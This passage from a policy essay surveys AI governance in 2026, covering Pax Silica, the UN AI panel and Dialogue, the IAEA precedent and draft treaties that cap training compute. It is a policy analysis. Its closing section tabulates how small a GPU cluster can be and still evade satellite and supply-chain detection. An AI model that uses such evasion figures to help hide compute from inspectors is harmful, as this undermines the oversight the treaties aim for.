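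American courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

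Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June extends the policy beyond one company, ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The case for this is that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how a country defends itself, and that a general can't depend on software whose maker may object during a war. But Anthropic's refusal also protected citizens from surveillance by their own government, and the memorandum gives other companies a financial reason not to do the same. National control can make AI safer or remove one of the few limits on its use, depending on what the government wants.

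### Pax Silica

The main American coalition for AI began on 12 December 2025, when seven governments signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*. They called a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to their economic security. They also said they intended to invest together, build trusted data centres and models, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. By the end of a summit in Washington in June 2026, the coalition had 24 signatories:

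| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| At the launch, December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| At the summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

A 25th had joined by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF. Taiwan only endorsed the principles, in a separate statement. At the June summit, 35 countries including the United States also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favours entrepreneurship and innovation and contains little that would bind its signatories.

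The Pax Silica declaration is not binding either. WAICO has a treaty, a Council and a Secretariat, while Pax Silica relies on its declaration and coordination by the US State Department. Its first funding round was for three planned grants of $1 million to $50 million each. Even at the maximum, the total would be about 0.02 per cent of what the largest American cloud companies expect to spend on infrastructure this year. The money is for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

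Pax Silica could still matter more than WAICO, because its members make things every AI developer needs. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. The members could widen the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already apply, and China could not block them because it is not a member.

The members don't share control over American models, though. The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). On that day Europeans still could not use Fable 5 because of an order from the US government, which leads the coalition. The declaration did not require Washington to consult its partners before issuing such an order or to restore their access.

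Some governments have avoided choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In October China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo, which cited a Brussels news service.

### Countries that want their own AI

Governments that build no frontier models depend on someone else under either American or Chinese control. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and called this a problem of digital sovereignty. The Indian Express described a growing fear that safety could become a "cloak" for denying technology to other countries, and gave the June shutdown as an example.

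The European Union has one of the more ambitious plans for reducing its dependence. Shortly before the EU joined Pax Silica, the Commission adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act to make Europe's semiconductor supply more resilient. The Commission argues that working with partners will help Europe become more sovereign. Europe already has some strengths, including Dutch chipmaking machines and the French developer Mistral AI.

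Europe could reduce its dependence on foreign models much sooner than its dependence on foreign chips. If a European hospital ran a European model in a European data centre, the US government could not have that model switched off overnight. But the data centre would probably still use American-designed chips made in Taiwan, and its owner would need more of them every few years. Kratsios is probably right that no country can make the whole AI stack alone.

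Partial independence may be enough for many purposes. A government that has its own weaker model, or a downloaded open-weight one, can keep its tax offices and hospitals running through a cutoff like the one in June, though it would lack the best models until the cutoff ended.

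## The United Nations and the other bodies that already exist

A government with a backup model can get through a cutoff like the one in June 2026, but it still has no say in whether there will be another. António Guterres, who steps down as UN Secretary-General at the end of December, thinks every government should have a say, through the UN, in how AI develops. Since 2025 the UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. Both compete for attention with half a dozen other forums, most of them smaller and richer.

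### The case for the UN

In a July 2026 speech to the Shanghai conference, published as *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (2026), Guterres argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table" because AI will affect everyone. He also made the practical point that systems that cross borders need international standards. The UN has 193 member states, and no AI forum outside the UN system has nearly as many.

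The best-known evidence that countries are being left out is in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a UN advisory body. It puts "representation gaps" first among the failings of AI governance. The advisers looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

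That count can make the exclusion look more serious than it was. Most of the seven initiatives were voluntary, so a country that missed them lost influence over the wording but was not bound by it. The count is also out of date, since the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit had 88 endorsements within a day or so, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. The 118 countries were also never shut out of the UN itself, where the General Assembly adopted China's AI resolution by consensus in 2024.

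A body that includes everyone has a better claim to make rules, but it needs information, staff and some way of getting powerful states to comply. Guterres more or less concedes that the UN lacks these. In November he said that power was passing from states to a few companies and people, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments represent their countries at the UN, so a Belarusian journalist has no more say there than her government allows.

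Guterres's ambitions for the UN have become more modest. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that the UN should create a new body for AI, as it had for nuclear energy, aviation safety and climate change, according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023). A year later the advisory body considered an international AI agency but recommended lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office. Guterres endorsed them, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue.

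### The scientific panel

The legal basis for both is General Assembly resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. The resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them.

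According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but under the nationality rule they have only four of the Panel's 40 seats.

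The Panel published that report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. It found that developers set their own risk thresholds and largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time there is good evidence of it.

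I read these findings as a case for outside inspection, but the Panel can't make that case. The resolution limits it to reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Panel can't set rules, enforce standards, or demand anything from a company. Its members synthesize existing research, so when a developer stops disclosing how it trained a model, they know no more than any other reader. The Panel's mandate also excludes military AI.

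Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the negotiating bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominations. In the end, the Panel's findings need no approval from the UN. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown. Its assessments take six or seven years, far too long for AI. The AI panel reports every year, which leaves less time for review.

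The Panel's funding has drawn criticism too. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that three high-income governments and a private fund built on technology wealth are paying for a body that warns about the power of rich countries and technology firms. It also compares the Panel's handling of members' interests with that of other scientific bodies, such as the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual disclosures in a searchable database. The Panel could easily do the same. But its report is blunt about corporate concentration, which is at least some evidence that the donors have not softened it.

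### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Guterres opened the meeting by complaining that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, Tanner and colleagues report. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defended the UN's role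 and digital sovereignty, Zhang reported for the Chinese news service ECNS. Neither the United States nor China moved from its known position.

The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. States did not vote on it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

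- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

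No one would have to change a policy to agree with any of this. The co-chairs also described the UN's role cautiously, as a "distinctive convening platform". In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, from September 2025, Guterres had claimed more, calling the UN the world's "principal venue" for the subject.

The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. So a UN process that governments steer will probably spend more time helping poorer countries use AI than restraining the companies that build it. That is a reasonable priority for a country with no AI industry and unreliable electricity. But universal membership will probably do less to control frontier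 models than Guterres's speeches suggest.

The UN says that the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. It meets once a year for one or two days and, like the Panel, must leave out military uses.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Before the first session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue aim for a global roadmap to move "from fragmentation to execution". The new co-chairs have a fairly similar task, which is to consult governments and seek a common understanding of the priorities. That understanding will feed into a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

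At that review, the Assembly may widen the mandates of both bodies or let the Dialogue lapse. The resolution provides for annual meetings but schedules only those in 2026 and 2027, and participants in a Brookings discussion in July understood that the Dialogue would meet only once more.

### A framework within a year

At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on member states to develop within the next year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists what the framework would cover: shared safeguards, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. Countries would also tell each other about serious incidents.

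Independent evaluation of every frontier model would go well beyond anything the UN does now. But Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation and would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions. At the end of the summit, Guterres was asking states to "begin discussions", which is much less than finishing a framework in a year. Nobody has proposed who would do the overseeing.

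Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* (roughly, "Biggest transfer of power in human history") found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres will also leave office before the year is up, and his successor may not care about the deadline. In 2023 he set an earlier deadline, calling for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but shortly before the Bridgetown summit the negotiators in Geneva only extended their talks until 2028. Civilian safety tests may be easier to agree on than weapons, though they involve the same companies and many of the same secrets.

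Interest among governments is growing. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

More concretely, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an AI lab to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She also wants purchase contracts to let governments shut off AI products they have bought. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little power to dictate terms to OpenAI, but a supplier would find it harder to refuse if fifty small countries wrote the same clause into their contracts. The UN could draft such a clause without American or Chinese permission.

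Money is another obstacle. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, partly so that countries can test models in their own languages and conditions. OpenAI will spend about that much on compute in three weeks this year. The summit's declaration lists no donors for the fund. A UN-backed network for training and cooperation is further along, with 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

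### The other bodies compared

Most other forums have fewer members than the UN, but some have achieved more among those members. The table lists them alongside WAICO and the IAEA.

| Body | Who belongs | Legal force | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 40 experts on the Panel; all 193 UN members may join the Dialogue | None | None |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | 44 mostly rich countries when they merged in 2024 | Voluntary principles | None |
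| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 and the EU | Voluntary code for companies | None; companies report on themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that ratify it | Binding on those states | No international inspectors for AI labs |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 92 countries and organizations in 2026 | Voluntary declarations | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | None | Members test models if developers agree |
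| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 from AI companies | Voluntary pledge | None; signatories promise some outside testing |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | A treaty, apparently without power to bind members | None announced |
| IAEA | About 180 states | Binding safeguards agreements with states | Yes, for nuclear material; none for AI |

The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and later absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, which brought in India, Brazil, Senegal and a few others. The principles are voluntary, but lawmakers who needed a definition of an AI system have borrowed the OECD's. The definition in the Council of Europe's convention is nearly word for word the same, and the EU's AI Act uses a very similar one.

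The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs a scheme in which companies publish answers to questions about how they follow the code. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the June summit in Évian didn't mention it. Six technology companies did send executives to the summit, though, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

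#### A treaty with three exemptions

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention is the only treaty in the table that sets rules for AI itself. States that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for transparency, oversight and accountability for harm. For private companies, a state can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures".

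Three exemptions leave most of what is in dispute outside the convention. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention also excludes all national defence, and research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A company can therefore train a frontier model, and in most cases study it internally, without the convention applying. The convention does apply if a welfare office then uses the model to decide who gets benefits, and citizens of countries that have ratified it may be better off as a result.

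#### Summits, institutes and the Paris Call

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with a narrow subject, the risks of frontier AI. All 28 governments present, including those of the United States and China, signed the declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. Later meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi had more participants and covered more subjects. In New Delhi the signatories recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and called for a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice.

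The summits have still produced two useful results. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, for which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have.

The safety institutes come closest to inspecting frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first ones around the time of the Bletchley summit, and a network of them started in 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, while individual institutes such as Britain's examine unreleased models. The institutes have experts and sometimes get deep access to models, but only when the developer agrees. Kenya has been in the network from the start and has since signed up to WAICO.

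The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest of these arrangements. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. The Paris Call is unusual because it commits governments and developers to the same text, but the words "where appropriate" allow a developer to decide that testing is unnecessary.

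### Can states simply pick the weakest forum?

Critics of having so many bodies worry that a government can avoid demanding rules and still look cooperative. The United States, for example, signed the declaration at Bletchley, refused the one in Paris in 2025, and signed again in New Delhi, where the text required little. Each choice had almost no consequences for it, because another summit was always coming. Guterres warned in February 2026 that without a common baseline "fragmentation wins", and that incompatible rules would raise costs and weaken safety, according to allAfrica's *Science-Led Governance of AI Can Help Power Sustainable Development*.

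Having so many meetings also favours governments with large staffs. In about six weeks of summer 2026, officials could have attended the G7 summit, the Pax Silica summit, the UN Dialogue, two other UN conferences in Geneva, the Shanghai conference and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings. The US State Department can send people to most of these, but a small foreign ministry has to choose, and may well pick the meetings where the host pays for its officials' flights.

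But I doubt that merging the forums would produce stronger rules. If the single forum worked by consensus, as China wants, the United States or China could block any strong rule, whereas today a smaller group can go ahead without them. The Council of Europe could write a binding convention partly because China took no part in the negotiations. Governments make weak commitments mainly because they want to, and having many forums makes this easier to hide.

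Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the bodies can divide the work. One participant in the Brookings discussion saw the UN as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating institutions that already exist. Guterres seems to accept a similar role, since he wants compatible national approaches instead of a single model for every country. Two examples show that this can work. The European convention uses the OECD's definition, and Bengio leads both scientific reports, which should at least keep them from contradicting each other by accident. A sensible next step would be for the safety institutes to design common tests, the OECD to maintain a common format for incident reports, and the UN to share both with countries that belong to neither group.

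The work is badly divided. Several bodies offer training to developing countries, including the UN network, WAICO and the American programmes, but nobody has the job of checking what happens inside a frontier lab and acting on the result, so coordinating the existing bodies can't fill that gap.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. This could give a voluntary pledge some force without creating a new body. If the European Union adopted this condition, Google and Meta would have a strong commercial reason to sign. Regulators would first have to replace "where appropriate" with a list of the models that need testing, the people who may test them and the results that would keep a product off the market.

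## An inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

Governments already let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive industrial sites. IAEA inspectors visit power stations, fuel factories and enrichment plants to measure nuclear material and compare it with the official records. Several people, including the head of OpenAI, have suggested creating a similar agency for frontier AI labs. They have different kinds of agency in mind, and some want one that would do far more than the IAEA has ever been able to do.

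### From owning the atom to inspecting it

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology relied on ownership more than inspection. Early in 1946 a group of officials, businessmen and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, advised the US government that inspectors could never keep up with countries that ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants. They proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous part of the industry, including the mines, and leave only the safer work to states. Cheating would be easy to recognize, because any national plant that enriched uranium would be illegal whatever its purpose.

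Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, took the plan to the UN in June 1946. He added a demand that violators face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had the bomb, while the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested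 its own bomb in 1949.

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and it began work in 1957. A country could get nuclear material, equipment and training through the agency if it agreed not to use them for military purposes and let inspectors check. The inspectors could look only at what these agreements covered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, went much further by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to put all its nuclear material under safeguards.

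Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate about disarmament, but meanwhile they keep their weapons and let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. So the IAEA mostly inspects countries that don't have the bomb, to make sure they don't build one.

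### What the inspectors can do

A country under full safeguards declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit to weigh and sample the material and check it against the accounts. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI chips. It reports that nuclear safeguards cover more than 700 declared facilities and use 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

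A serious flaw in this system became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had been working secretly on a bomb, partly in undeclared buildings at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement now in force in more than 140 states. A state that accepts it must give the agency more information, for instance about its mines and production of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

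The 35 governments on the Board of Governors decide how to respond to a suspected violation. Some seats go to the members with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the rest. No government has a veto on the Board. It can find a state in non-compliance, withdraw the agency's technical help, and report the state to the UN Security Council. Sanctions are then up to the Security Council, where five governments have vetoes, or to individual countries. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) considers the model's main limit to be that the agency can establish facts, but enforcement depends on what the great powers want.

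### Iran and the limits of inspection

The case of Iran shows what the IAEA can do and the limits of its power. Whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, inspectors confirmed violations, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The sanctions that followed led to negotiations and a 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit.

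In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the country has not let inspectors into the damaged ones since. When the Board passed another critical resolution that November, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections there (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began in February 2026.

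The Board reported Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia voted against the move and both can veto Security Council resolutions.

Before the bombing, inspectors had measured about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but nobody has verified this stockpile for well over a year. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where one new enrichment plant is. In November the agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared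 material, according to *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (The Times of Israel).

The inspectors did fairly well. They found the violations, and while they had access they knew how much uranium Iran had and how highly enriched it was. But the governments that wanted to punish Iran could not agree with those that wanted to protect it, and the attempt to solve the problem by force ended the inspections. Iran now says talks on monitoring can't go on while it is under threat of attack.

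Chemical weapons inspectors have had similar trouble. Their organization suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, as Wasil recounts.

Nuclear diplomacy is in poor shape. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and this year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that governments can rebuild the old treaty system now that China is becoming a third nuclear peer. This makes it a strange time to copy the IAEA, although the agency has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

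### What people mean by an IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement published in May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for AI far more capable than today's. Projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and projects below the threshold would be exempt. They did not specify who would sit on the authority's board or what would happen to a country that refused.

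Altman repeated the comparison in vaguer terms in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and stressed that it should be able to respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also warned that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". By July he was proposing a "simple framework" in the Financial Times, which Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. Such a forum, led by the country where OpenAI operates, would be very different from an authority that can inspect the company.

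Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, but despite its name it would have little in common with the IAEA's inspectorate. It would collect evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They would start with willing countries such as Britain, India, Japan and the Gulf states, building on the existing network of AI safety institutes, and let the United States and China join later. The agency could open fairly soon, because no powerful state would have to give anything up. But it would begin without authority over labs in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

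Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, argued for something similar in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. He thinks the United States and China are unlikely for now to agree a binding treaty on the pace of AI, and would start with an international standards body modelled on those for global finance.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a much more drastic proposal in his June essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He wants countries to prohibit AI that could overpower their own security forces, because he thinks nobody knows how to control it. Treaty members would monitor the chip supply chain, track large data centres by satellite, and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build the banned AI. The proposal shares the IAEA's emphasis on verification, but the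 essay doesn't describe an agency, so members would apparently do most of the monitoring and enforcement themselves. Miotti repeated his call for a ban in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have written the most detailed plan, a complete draft treaty with commentary on each article. The institute's researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

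The draft divides training runs by the number of operations they use. It forbids runs above 10^24, which is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Several good models had already used more than that by 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models but may not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

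To enforce this, members would track the chips. Within 120 days they would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared calculations to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't be sure about a facility, its chips would have to be switched off. Countries outside the treaty would normally get no chips.

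The limit of 16 chips is slightly below what Kimi K3 needs, so even a hospital running that model on its own computers would have to move those computers into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

The draft also bans research into more efficient ways of training general AI, because efficiency gains would gradually make any fixed limit on training operations ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would allow work on narrower uses such as medical diagnosis.

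An Executive Council would run this system. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which could admit others later. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. The head could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed on them, so a country such as Brazil or Germany could be bound by a rule it had no vote on.

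The Council decides by consensus, so either of its members, China or the United States, could block a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. By contrast, no country has a veto on the IAEA's Board, so the Board could at least find a great power's ally in breach. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues propose encouraging each side's intelligence services to watch the other, protecting whistleblowers, and keeping inspectors permanently at declared sites. Members could also act on their own evidence. As a last resort, the draft lets them sabotage or bomb a data centre in any country, member or not, to stop superintelligence.

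*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same threshold of 10^24 but would be governed very differently. Every member would have one vote in a yearly conference, and a council of 15 would include the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order a surprise inspection anywhere. This is fairer to smaller countries and stops the United States or China from blocking an inspection alone, but it gives both countries much more reason to stay out. The other draft is more realistic, although it lets each of them block inspections and they are the two countries that most need inspecting.

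Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Their draft may also be late, because it concentrates on preventing new training. They warn that once models can do a large part of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which is far more intrusive. In August 2025, they judged that models had not clearly reached that point. Since then, researchers at OpenAI have been handing a rapidly growing amount of their work to coding agents.

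### How small a cluster can hide

How well a limit on training can be enforced depends on how well inspectors can find the chips. An H100 realistically trains at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A hundred chips need about 289 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how easy it is to find data centres of different sizes. The table combines their results with the same calculation for two thresholds:

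| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Power | What an observer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | 0.1 MW | Very little; it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | 10 MW | Large cooling units that satellites can usually pick out |
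| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 100 MW | A site that is very difficult to hide |

If the limit is 10^26, a cheat who wants to finish within a year needs about 8,000 chips, close to the size at which satellites become useful. If the limit is 10^24, 100 chips are enough. These would cost about $3 million at the 2025 price, and their electricity use would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses. The stricter treaty is therefore much harder to verify. A 2025 plan by Miotti and others sets its ban at 10^27, a thousand times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The higher limit is easier to police but permits far more capable models.

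The evidence that satellites can find data centres is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source project, whose software recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the result holds only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could keep even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret.

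Sales records offer another way to find chips. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. A government that had most of that million could run a very large secret project, but almost certainly no government does.

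Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about the rest of the problem. Few companies make advanced chips, their memory or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could track almost every new chip from the factory. At known data centres, they could cut the power as a last resort. If both measures worked, nobody could add to a hidden stock of chips, and the existing ones would wear out or become obsolete within some years. But more efficient training methods would make each hidden chip more useful in the meantime, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

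### Is a chip like uranium?

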